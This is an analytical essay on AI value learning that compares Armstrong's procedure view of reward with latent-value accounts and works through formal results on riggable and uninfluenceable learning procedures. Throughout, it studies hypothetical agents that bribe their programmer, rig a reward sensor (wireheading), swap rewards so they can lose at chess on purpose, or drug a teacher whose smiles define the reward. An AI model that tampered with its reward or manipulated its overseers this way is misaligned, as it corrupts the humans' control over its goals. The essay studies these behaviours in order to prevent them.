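Armstrong argues more broadly that even a designer who never builds a bribing agent should think in terms of procedures. He bases this on the contrast in *Learning values, or defining them?* between a teapot in space, which is either there or not, and the disputed 1986 football match, whose winner depends on what we mean by winning.

The first complaint in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* is that papers on value learning supply only a procedure P and call it an estimate of a true reward R. In the essay's example, someone orders Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant, says how good it was, recommends it to friends, and later goes back and orders it again. This is evidence that they like hot pot, but very weak evidence if the restaurant's owner is a mobster to whom they owe money, their boss, or their probation officer. If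 the owner is their child or their lover, the evidence is weaker for other reasons. A machine that ignores who owns the restaurant will become more confident in its mistake with each visit. P has to contain everything that distinguishes these cases, and calling P an estimator of R does not explain how that information got there.

People who believe in a hidden reward know this too. They would say the machine has a misspecified behavioural model and correct it. Armstrong's second complaint is that a designer with a true reward in mind is slower to suspect P itself, and tries to make it converge better. Better convergence doesn't fix some flaws. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017) cites a survey of Americans in 1950. When asked first whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 per cent agreed, and 66 per cent then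 agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, 90 per cent supported the American journalists and 73 per cent the communist ones.

A procedure that asks about communist journalists first returns 36 per cent, and one that asks about them second returns 73 per cent. A larger sample would make each figure more precise but wouldn't close the gap. We could treat the order of the questions as a source of bias and correct for it, but we would first have to make a decision about P by choosing what counts as an unbiased survey. Armstrong thinks that most of the people who changed their answers had no firm view. They had some sympathy for a free press and some for national loyalty, and the first question brought one or the other to mind. A machine that chose the order of the questions could use it to choose which answer it got.

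The essay's last claim is that the argument holds even if people do have true rewards. This claim rests on the lack of a satisfactory definition of a true reward. Without one, a designer who changes beta or adds a question can examine what the procedure does, but can't tell whether the change has brought it any closer to the true reward.

Armstrong also says that his habit of treating R as non-existent led him to discover several problems in value-learning algorithms. This personal evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who believes in a true reward could have found the fault in the cake-or-death agent the same way he did. In his 2012 essay, he diagnosed the fault by noticing that the agent could predict which way its own values would move, and his proposed remedy, "conservation of expected correctness", is Yudkowsky's rule applied to values. But in that essay he already measured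 the correctness of a value by whatever system of value learning the agent uses, so he was thinking in terms of procedures from the beginning.

### Can a definition be wrong?

If the learning procedure defines the reward, the procedure seems unable to get the reward wrong, as a reader of *Learning values, or defining them?* argued in a comment. Suppose a designer defines the reward as whatever the programmer says. An agent that bribes the programmer to change their answer has then learnt the reward correctly and gone on to maximise it. On the hidden-reward view, by contrast, if the programmer wanted cake and was bribed to say otherwise, the agent is wrong about the reward.

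Armstrong replies that we can judge a definition by its formal properties and by its results. The cake-or-death agent illustrates the formal test. Suppose bribing the programmer lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 under both reward functions. The agent then values bribing the programmer and causing three deaths at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and causing three deaths without asking anyone at 1.5, so it prefers the bribe. But the deaths are the same in both cases, so the bribe only lowers its reward, from 3 to 2.5 under the death reward and from 0 to −0.5 under the cake reward. Because the agent does worse under both, we can tell that something is wrong with it without knowing what the programmer really wants. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never wastes reward in this way if it follows the best policy for an unriggable procedure, one whose expected result does not depend on the agent's policy.

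Formal tests of this kind catch only some bad procedures. The machine that asks a guard at random passes them, and *Learning and manipulating learning* calls its method a perfectly valid learning process. But one guard lies and the other does not, so the answer is no more reliable than a coin toss. In a comment on the same essay, a critic of the 2020 paper describes a procedure that always returns the same reward function, which counts how much the human teacher smiles. The agent can't shift the result of its learning, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. On the hidden-reward view, the first procedure fails because the guard's answer carries no information about what people prefer, and the second fails because smiles are not what the teacher wants.

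Armstrong does not claim that the formal tests are sufficient. The essay puts "how to learn" before "what to learn". A designer should first check that a procedure tracks some fact about the world that the machine cannot set for itself, and only then ask whether it is the right fact. This order is sensible because a procedure that fails the first check will track the right fact only by luck. But the objection was about the second check, and the reply to it has to rely on results.

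Results have to be judged by some standard. When Armstrong and colleagues report the "true" reward that agents earned in their simulated version of the career example, "true" means according to what the mother would say, because the paper stipulates that her answer is correct. Outside a simulation, *Learning values, or defining them?* proposes judging a definition by whether it is acceptable for its intended use. For example, if the official result defines who won a football match, a team can win by breaking the rules where the referee doesn't see it. That definition could be acceptable to a betting shop but not to a historian of cheating.

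We define human values to get a machine to do what people would want, so people must judge the definition using the same values they are trying to define. Armstrong accepts this in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, where he asks whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values and replies: "do you want it to?" Making human values precise involves choices that already express values. For example, anyone who decides to give weight to drunken preferences will probably do so while sober, guided by their sober values.

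A defender of hidden rewards could say that these sober judgements are evidence about a true reward, and that Armstrong has brought it back under another name. Armstrong comes close to conceding that the two positions differ little, suggesting in a footnote to *Learning and manipulating learning* that the disagreement with moral realists, who hold that there are facts about what is valuable, is mainly one of emphasis. Armstrong stresses that we cannot work out preferences without assumptions and so need to find good ones, while the realists stress that we can work out preferences once we have made the good and obvious assumptions. In the case of the hot pot and the mobster, almost everyone would make the same assumptions, so both descriptions lead to the same machine. In the survey about journalists, the assumptions are not obvious, and a designer who thinks they are may never notice having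 chosen between 36 and 73 per cent.

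## A middle view: reward as a latent quantity known only through its evidence

A designer who doubts that people carry a finished reward function can still treat reward as a hidden variable and infer it with Bayes' rule. Statisticians call a quantity latent if they never observe it directly but infer it from things they do observe. Such a quantity can help predict the observations whether or not it corresponds to a separate object. Two recent accounts treat reward in the human mind this way, with felt signals such as pleasure or disgust as the evidence. The machine in the tea example sees only which cup the person takes, so neither account applies to it without a further step.

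### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as though they could be wrong about what they value. Someone tries a thing they thought they wanted and finds it disappointing, or decides that a goal they pursued for years was only a social script. John Wentworth and David Lorell take this talk literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They propose that the brain has beliefs about a person's values and updates them using reward signals, much as it updates other beliefs using other evidence.

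Their example is a diner's first plate of escamoles. It tastes good, so the diner's estimate of the dish goes up. Somebody mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, and disgust brings the estimate down. Somebody else says they are very healthy, which raises it again without any new reward signal, because the diner already values health. Finally, the diner reflects that an aversion to putting insects in one's mouth is automatic, and gives the disgust less weight.

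Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Lorell's example is wet pavement, which is weaker evidence of rain once we know the sprinklers were on. Suppose a diner feels disgust if they have an automatic aversion to a dish, if their values count against it, or both, and that each cause has an independent probability of 0.5. Feeling disgust raises the probability that their values count against the dish from 0.5 to 0.67. But if the diner already knows about the aversion, the probability stays at 0.5, because they would feel disgust whatever their values. The empty coffee jar explained away the tea drinker's choice in the same way.

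This leaves open what the beliefs are about. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, ask the reader to imagine a television showing a "squirgle", an unfamiliar object that a piece of code generated once and that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the squirgle and predict that the scratch will be there later, and the pictures are much harder to predict without the concept of a squirgle. Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values are real in this sense, to the extent that the person's reward signals can be "compactly represented as generated by some consistent valuation".

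Whether reward signals compress in this way is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the signals might not, and write that a sceptic who says there is nothing for people to estimate "would be entirely correct" in that case. They don't test the claim, which would take a long record of somebody's reward signals. Although the survey about communist journalists recorded answers rather than feelings, it gives some reason for caution, because a short description of those answers would have to mention the order of the questions as well as what people valued.

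### One set of values or two?

The same standard distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. If a different squirgle appears on the screen, the shortest account of the pictures contains two squirgles. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was also there in the earlier pictures, one squirgle is enough, and only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as changes in values, because the body gives different rewards over a long period. Their contrasting example is someone who thinks they value power but turns out to be squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If that person would have felt that way all along, they were wrong about their values, which stayed the same.

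Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe a set of values and 5 bits to record each reward that those values fail to predict. Someone has a child, and afterwards 10 of their rewards don't fit their old values. One set of values with 10 exceptions takes 150 bits and two sets with no exceptions take 200, so the shorter account is that their values stayed the same. With 40 exceptions, one set takes 300 bits, so the shorter account is that their values changed. The test's result depends on these bit counts as well as on the rewards, and somebody has to choose a way of describing values before the bits can be counted.

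One reader objected that this account equates values with rewards. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but rats short of salt find it rewarding. The reader thought it more illuminating to say that the rats always value keeping their bodies in balance than that they switch from disliking salt to valuing it. The reply was that compression leads to the same conclusion, because a single rule, that salt is good when the body lacks it, accounts for the rewards both before and after the shortage. On this account, the rats' values have not changed.

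The reply works for the rats because an experimenter can deprive them of salt and see that the rule holds. The power example is harder because the verdict depends on earlier feelings the person never had. We can only use the pattern in the rewards they did have to extrapolate what they would have felt.

### Which signals to trust

If half the television screen turns solid blue, a viewer will conclude that the set is faulty, because faulty televisions often do that and squirgles never have. Wentworth and Lorell say we should treat a drug rush the same way. Drugs are well known to interfere with reward signals, so the rush is poor evidence that the user's values have changed.

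Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with this more than with anything else in the essay. Some people say that a drug is hacking their reward system, while others say that they like it and want more. Byrnes thinks the difference is whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug feels good or bad. People who feel good about it treat the desire as their own and start planning to take the drug again, while those who feel bad about it, perhaps for social reasons, describe the urge as an intrusion. Byrnes also describes someone whose allergy pill makes them sleepy. At first they resist the tiredness, but then they give up on their work and decide they want to sleep. The person stops treating the pill's effect on the signal as interference, even though the effect hasn't changed.

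The reply was that this is compatible with the essay. A person's model of the world includes a model of themselves, so the drug and the thought of pursuing it can produce different rewards, and the person can value each separately. This fits the facts Byrnes describes but leaves open which of the two values a helper should act on.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's first essay took the same point further, arguing that without a real object behind the screen, nothing can settle whether the blue half is a fault or part of the picture. Two people could disagree forever about whether some pleasure expresses their true values or corrupts the signal, and both could be consistent with all the data.

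On this view, values are like the temperature of a gas. In the standard model, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities spread. Someone who knew every velocity would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, even though the model contains nothing else to observe. Uncertainty that no data can remove is therefore normal for a latent quantity. If two people have similar rewards and still disagree about their values, the difference must be in their priors.

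This is a larger concession than the comparison with temperature suggests. With 200 velocity measurements, the remaining uncertainty is about 10 per cent of the temperature and shrinks as the number of particles grows, so almost any reasonable prior gives nearly the same answer. But if "the drug reveals what I value" and "the drug corrupts the signal" predict the same rewards, observing more rewards can't distinguish them, and the choice between them depends on the prior.

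Another reader imagined someone who loses all their reward signals and receives a controller for programming new ones. This person would probably restore their old pleasures and dislikes. Their values would then be determining the signals, which suggests that values are more than a pattern in the signals. The reply is an analogy between the brain and a messaging app that stores its messages in a database and keeps copies in a faster cache. If somebody wipes the database, the engineers can refill it from the cache, but in normal operation the database is still the authoritative record. Cached estimates of value could likewise restore a lost reward stream.

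Milder versions of the case are fairly common, though. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, and describes them as in effect editing their own reward function to match what they have learned to value. These people are changing the database to fit the cache, even though the database is working normally.

### A signal and its target

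Paul de Font-Reaulx of the University of Michigan starts from a different problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a single number and also tries to maximise it. De Font-Reaulx thinks nothing in a human being plays both roles. If the number is an innate signal triggered by food, sex or injury, then science and love are only means to more of that signal. If it is the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, we still need to explain how anyone learned those goals.

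De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that the reward signal is evidence about a latent quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares the signal to the light that reaches the retina, which carries information about an object's distance but is not the distance itself. This evidential reading differs from the constitutive reading, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to the textbooks and which treats reward itself as the agent's target.

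In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u of each step, in which the agent takes action a in state s and reaches a new state s′. After each step the agent receives an observation o, such as a feeling of pleasure, and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, as the tea machine did after each cup. If the agent's model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading, its belief concentrates on the true parameter, θ*.

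Animals need not do this calculation. Temporal-difference learning is a simpler method that stores an estimate V(s) of how much value will follow each state and corrects it after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,o + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here γ discounts the future and α sets the size of the correction. When a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the pleasure exceeds what it expected, so its estimate for the sound goes up. De Font-Reaulx notes that, under standard assumptions and with a separate entry for each state, the estimates converge on true long-run basic value if the signal is right on average:

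$$E[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s, a, s')$$

Random noise in the signal averages out, but bias does not. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and a doughnut 0.2, but the apple's signal averages 0.3 and the doughnut's averages 1. The agent's estimates will settle at 0.3 and 1, and eating more of either food will not correct them. The agent has to learn of the error in some other way. De Font-Reaulx allows for this, giving the example of someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories and then wants it less.

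Byrnes doubted that the constitutive and evidential readings differ. He considers a reward function to be whatever code fills the reward slot in an algorithm, and treats what the trained agent comes to care about as a separate technical question. When asked for an algorithm of each kind, de Font-Reaulx gave temporal-difference learning as the constitutive example. For the evidential kind, de Font-Reaulx described an agent that maximises a quantity θ while observing θ plus random noise, and knew of no well-known algorithm that matches this exactly, but named assistance games as a close relative.

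Byrnes's doubt seems right about temporal-difference learning on its own. The correction rule is the same on either reading, so it produces the same estimates and behaviour. The latent quantity matters only when an agent has another source of information, such as the calorie label, and can use it to discount the signal. Without one, the agent may be unable to learn the hidden target. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reports that when reward depends on a state the agent can't perceive, learning to maximise it is in general impossible without further assumptions.

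### Treating reward as evidence can still go wrong

Both accounts are supposed to protect against wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent would not do this, because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own target. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar claim and credit an idealised version of their model to Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. But Everitt and Hutter found that treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent wireheading.

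In their model, a principal with a true utility function observes the state of the world and sends the agent a reward equal to the utility of that state. The agent doesn't know the function, so it updates on the reward that reaches its sensor, keeping only the candidate functions that give the state exactly that utility. The average utility under the remaining candidates therefore equals the reward at the sensor, so an agent that maximises expected utility does the same as one that maximises reward.

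Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, the report rules out the true function, leaving only the one under which the loss is worth 1. The agent therefore chooses to lose, because it values that outcome above a neutral position.

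Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe have the same probabilities as the rewards its beliefs about utility imply. With the fixed sensor, it expects to observe 1 with certainty, but it believes the probability that losing has a reward of 1 is only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. They prove that under every permitted action, the agent's beliefs about utility obey conservation of expected evidence. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a toy world with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a rigged sensor, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only unrigged ones.

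The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two sets of probabilities to agree whenever the sensor reports the reward accurately. An agent with a correct model of its own sensor would probably not need this agreement, but Everitt and Hutter fear that such a model is too hard to specify in most cases. De Font-Reaulx's rational agent needs similar knowledge, since we can discount an optical illusion only once we know it is one.

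### What this means for a machine

Everitt and Hutter note that inverse reinforcement learning fits their framework if the evidence is a person's action instead of a numerical reward signal. Actions are less direct evidence. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, rewards shape a person's beliefs about their values, those beliefs guide the person's actions, and a machine learning from that person observes only the actions. Someone who overestimates how much they value power will mislead the machine even if they act perfectly rationally on that belief.

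Reading the reward signals directly might not solve this. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* gives reasons for pessimism about human reward functions as a target for AI. One is that standard theory treats reward as an input to the agent, but an organism must generate the signal itself by working out from its senses how rewarding something is. The theory's "agent" therefore corresponds to only part of a person, and a designer would have to decide whether the machine should serve that part.

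A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's first essay described a related choice for designers. The machine could find the process a person's brain uses to compute values and apply it to new situations. Or it could look for good models of people that include values as a component, and discard much of the detail about the brain. The second option fits better with treating reward as a latent quantity, but someone has to specify what makes a model good.

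Wentworth and Lorell's answer would be compression, a rule that takes a record of rewards and returns a set of values. This puts them closer to the procedure view than their talk of "actual values" suggests. The rule is more constrained than most, because the rewards are facts about a brain and may not compress. But when two descriptions fit the rewards equally well, as with the drug, the result depends on a prior that a machine's designer would have to supply.

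De Font-Reaulx's account looks more like the hidden-reward view, since basic value never changes and the convergence result holds only if there is a true θ* to converge on. But de Font-Reaulx says the account doesn't require values to exist in the world, and defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and we can explain everything about his psychology even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate. If nothing does, Kurt's signals cannot be right on average about how holy things are, and the convergence result doesn't apply to him. A machine built to serve Kurt could then learn only how he forms and revises his judgements of holiness, and its designer would have to decide which of those judgements to count.

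## When the two models are equivalent

A designer can write a learning procedure without believing in a true reward, and the machine that follows it may still act exactly as if there were one. In "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" (2020), Armstrong and colleagues worked out when this happens, using two properties of learning procedures. A procedure is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not alter. It is unriggable if its expected result is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable procedure has a hidden reward built into it. An unriggable procedure may not, but there is always some hidden reward that would produce the same results on average.

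### Two properties of a procedure

An agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over the possible environments, written ξ, and updates it as its history grows. Suppose that a rule η also assigns each environment μ a distribution over reward functions. In the tea example, the environment would include the person's taste as well as the contents of the cupboard, and η would assign the tea reward to every environment in which the person prefers tea. After a complete history h, the agent can average over the environments, weighting each by how probable it now is:

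$$P(R \mid h, \eta, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

This gives a distribution over rewards for every history, so it is a learning procedure. A procedure ρ is uninfluenceable, given the prior ξ, if some η yields exactly the probabilities P(R | h, ρ) in this way. The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about μ, but not which μ it is in.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) presents the hidden-reward view in different notation. It treats the user's intended reward function as a separate hidden variable that affects the data the user provides. The agent cannot observe this function directly, so to the agent it is one more unknown fact about the environment. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, translates this model into the terms of the pitfalls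 paper.

The definition of unriggable uses averages of reward functions. Half of one reward function plus half of another gives each history the mean of their two scores. Write e-rho of h for the average of the reward functions that ρ returns after h, weighted by their probabilities. Then ρ is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h)$$

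is the same for every policy π. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to rewards.

Every uninfluenceable procedure is unriggable. To see why, take the agent's expected final probability for some reward R and substitute the formula for an uninfluenceable procedure:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid \xi)$$

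By conservation of expected evidence, the agent's later beliefs about the environment average to its present belief, P(μ | ξ), so the right-hand side does not depend on the policy. The same argument works from any partial history, with the agent's current beliefs in place of the prior.

### One procedure, three priors

In the career example, the child's procedure returns the banker reward, R_B, if the chosen parent says "banker", and the doctor reward, R_D, if that parent says "doctor". There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would say "banker", in BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and DB and DD follow the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues keep the procedure fixed and change only the child's prior:

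| The child's prior | Expected reward after asking the mother | Expected reward after asking the father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB ½, DD ½ | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently: ¼ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They disagree in a known way: BD 1 | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents agree, η can assign R_B to BB and R_D to DD. The child can learn which of the two worlds it is in by asking either parent, and asking doesn't change which career is right.

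If they answer independently, the expected reward is still the same for both questions, so the procedure is unriggable. But no η produces it. Suppose one did. When the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the procedure returns R_B with certainty, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(R_B \mid \eta, BB) + P(R_B \mid \eta, BD)\right] = 1$$

Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and η must assign R_B to BD. When the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and the procedure returns R_D with certainty. By the same reasoning, η must assign R_D to BD, but it cannot assign probability 1 to both R_B and R_D.

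The child's choice of parent determines the career in both BD and DB, but in opposite directions, and the child does not know which world it is in. In a comment on Armstrong's comparison, Ryan Carey suggests a parallel with treatment effects in statistics. An uninfluenceable procedure is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects average to zero, such as a drug that cures half the patients and harms the other half just as much.

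With the third prior, the child knows both answers in advance and can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning. They also show how to make any such procedure uninfluenceable by using the output it would have returned under a fixed default policy.

The child may be able to rig the procedure even if the parents answer independently. The mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD) and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB), so the procedure is unriggable only if BD and DB are equally likely. If the mother says "banker" 80 per cent of the time and the father 50 per cent, independently, BD has a probability of 0.4 and DB 0.1, and the child can push its expected reward towards banking by asking the mother.

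Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) argues that a procedure that is unriggable but influenceable will usually become riggable when the agent gains new information. Suppose that the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker". BB and BD now each have a probability of ½. Asking the mother will certainly return R_B, while asking the father still returns each reward half the time, so the procedure has become riggable. If the parents are certain to agree, the diary reveals both answers and the choice of parent still makes no difference. Armstrong concludes that a procedure is uninfluenceable if it remains unriggable whatever the agent might find out.

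### The partial converse

Conversely, the main theorem in the pitfalls paper shows that if a procedure ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ over a set of environments, then there is a procedure ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly different set of environments, that meets three conditions: ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′; ξ′ gives every observation the same probability as ξ does after every history and action; and ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward function after every complete history. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions fix everything it will observe.

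R-rho scores each history with this expected reward function. The two procedures therefore have the same R-rho, so every policy has the same value under both and the same policies are best.

This is a closer match than the one between a learner and an agent with R-rho as its fixed goal, which must give the same score only to the history that actually happened. Under the theorem, ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward function, so they also give the same expected scores to histories that did not happen. No riggable procedure can be matched this way, because its expectation depends on the policy and the expectation of ρ′ can't. A hidden reward can therefore reproduce a learning procedure in expectation exactly when the procedure is unriggable.

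The theorem holds because there are usually more deterministic environments than histories. With two actions, two observations and two turns, for example, there are 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments. The proof requires choosing a reward function for each environment so that the average for each history has the required value, and the surplus of environments leaves many ways to do this.

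For the parents who answer independently, the original four environments are enough. Armstrong and colleagues give two sets of rewards that work:

| Environment | Reward from the proof's construction | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 2R_B |
| BD | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 0 |
| DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 0 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | 2R_D |

When the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, so the expected reward function under the proof's construction is

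$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) = R_B$$

as the original procedure requires. When the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely, and the same sum gives R_D. The alternative works too, since half of 2R_B plus half of nothing is R_B.

The strange figure of 3/2 comes from how the proof builds the reward. It starts from the child's initial average, ½R_B + ½R_D, and adds, for each question the child could ask, the amount by which the answer would move that average. Hearing "banker" from either parent would move it by ½R_B − ½R_D. In BB both parents would say "banker", so the proof adds this amount twice, although the child will ask only one of them, and the sum overshoots R_B. When the child asks the mother, it still doesn't know the father's answer, so the two amounts that answer might contribute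 cancel and the surplus disappears.

An agent can act on a reward function with a negative weight as easily as on any other. Armstrong's *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020) explains that if an agent will learn nothing more about its reward, only the average of its possible reward functions affects its behavior. Such an agent behaves identically whether it is evenly split between R_B and R_D, certain of a half-and-half mixture, or evenly split between the two 3/2 functions in the table. The theorem relies on this freedom to replace one distribution with another that has the same average, but the condition that the agent will learn nothing more limits what the theorem shows.

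### Does the reconstruction deserve the name "true reward"?

The two columns in the table are only a small sample. Let X be any reward function, and assign it to both BD and DB. If BB has the reward 2R_B − X and DD has 2R_D − X, the average reward is still correct after any answer from either parent. For example, X could be the number of pigeons the child feeds. In the world where both parents say "banker", the child's "true reward" would then be twice the banking reward minus one point for every pigeon fed. No answer the child can hear would be evidence against this reward, even though neither parent mentioned pigeons.

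The reward from the proof's construction also depends on how many people the child could have asked. Suppose there are ten relatives who answer independently, each equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The construction then assigns the reward 5.5R_B − 4.5R_D to the world in which all ten would say "banker". An eleventh relative would change that reward, even if the child never meant to ask them. The proof works backwards from the answers to a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward exists before the learning and helps cause what people say.

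If the parents agree, by contrast, the child can tell from a single answer that it is in BB, so the expected reward there must be R_B. The answer reflects something definite, and "true reward" seems a reasonable name for it.

Another way to find a hidden reward for the independent parents is to keep the ordinary R_B and R_D and change the child's beliefs about the world. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. There are then two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and "banker" and "doctor" have the same probabilities as before, whichever parent the child asks. The essay notes that the parents might instead have agreed on an answer beforehand, which is the first prior in the career example. A child who asks only one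 question can't tell whether its parents agree or answer independently, so it can treat the answer as evidence of a shared opinion and will never observe anything that contradicts this.

All four cases below give the same results as long as the child can ask only one question, but they differ once the child can also read the diary. Suppose the child reads there that the mother would say "banker", then asks the father, who says "doctor". The original procedure returns R_D. Under the proof's construction, the child knows it is in BD and ends up with ½R_B + ½R_D. Under the alternative in the table, the reward is zero whatever happens. A child who believed that the parents agree has observed something it thought impossible.

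Sometimes no set of rewards, however odd, will work on the environments the designer had in mind. In a variant from the appendix to the pitfalls paper, both parents write down their answers, the child chooses a parent, and then both answers are revealed, although only the chosen parent's counts. The child then knows exactly which environment it is in. In BD it ends up with R_B if it chose the mother and R_D if it chose the father, so BD would need two different rewards. The theorem still applies, but its proof requires adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one of them, choosing the mother makes the answers "banker" and "doctor", while choosing the father makes both of them "banker". The new prior gives all sixteen environments the same probability, which keeps each pair of answers as likely as before.

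A child with this prior assigns probability 3/4 to worlds where its choice changes the past. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the equivalence may require impossible environments. It also describes unriggability as a syntactic condition, which concerns only the algebra of the updates, and uninfluenceability as a semantic one, which concerns whether the procedure is learning about something in the world. The theorem shows that if the updates have the right algebra, we can write down a hidden reward. It gives no reason to think that this reward is in the parents or anyone else, so a designer who claims this needs evidence from outside the formalism.

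### Losing at chess on purpose

The difference between the two properties also affects behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can either do nothing or swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides as they are.

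The procedure is unriggable because swapping the rewards doesn't change the average reward function. If the agent does nothing, it gets the reward for a white win with probability ½, when the coin lands heads. If it swaps the rewards, it gets that same reward with probability ½, when the coin lands tails. But after a swap, the agent always earns its reward by losing. Against an equal opponent, it might win about half its games, but it can lose almost whenever it likes. The agent therefore swaps the rewards and tries to lose every game, although the designer wanted it to try to win.

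The timing of the swap matters because an agent that could swap the rewards after seeing the coin land heads could choose between them with certainty, which would make the procedure riggable. Unriggability prevents the agent from making one reward more likely on average, but the agent can still arrange in advance which reward will go with which circumstances.

Rohin Shah makes the same point with an example about schoolwork in the Alignment Newsletter (2020). A student doesn't yet know which of her projects will be easy. She might still manipulate her teacher into setting early deadlines for the easy projects and late deadlines for the hard ones, without changing the number of early deadlines. Shah thinks this would satisfy unriggability, and probably uninfluenceability too, depending on how one formalises the case.

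The theorem supports that suspicion. Since the chess procedure is unriggable, some uninfluenceable procedure matches it. One version supposes that there is a fixed fact about which colour ought to win, and that the coin always lands to match it. If white ought to win, the coin comes up heads when the agent does nothing and tails when it swaps. An agent with these beliefs isn't changing its reward. It still takes the same action, because it will then be playing the side that ought to lose, which is easier. So the same behaviour can be described as either manipulating the learning or pursuing a fixed hidden reward. We call it manipulation because we know that coins don't behave like that.

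A designer can prevent the swap by having the coin alone decide the reward, whatever the agent did beforehand. With an ordinary coin, this procedure is uninfluenceable and the agent plays to win. Uninfluenceability is therefore a useful guarantee when the agent's prior contains only environments that a designer would recognise as possible.

### A fixed reward for smiles

Even then, an agent that can't influence its learning may still have reason to manipulate the person it learns from. A procedure that always returns a reward for the teacher's smiles gives the agent a reason to drug the teacher, yet it meets both definitions because η can assign the smile reward to every environment. Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar mathematical safety properties, proposed this example in a comment. In the same comment, Holtman judges the paper's mathematical approach "most likely a dead end", because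 uninfluenceability does not have the effect its name suggests.

The example shows that an agent can gain by manipulating its teacher even if it cannot influence what it learns. The cake-or-death agent bribes its programmer to change its reward, whereas the smile agent already has its reward and drugs the teacher because that reward measures the teacher's face. Testing only the learning cannot detect this second kind of manipulation.

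It doesn't refute the theorem, which isn't about whether the reward is a good one. Armstrong and colleagues observe that relabelling the rewards in an unriggable procedure leaves it unriggable. If the parents agree, a child who becomes a doctor whenever they say "banker" still correctly learns a fact it can't control, but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

The example doesn't favour either view of reward. Someone who believes in a hidden reward can blame a prior that ruled out the true one, and someone who starts from the procedure can reject the definition. But because the formal properties are satisfied, both have to notice the problem by thinking about smiles and drugs.

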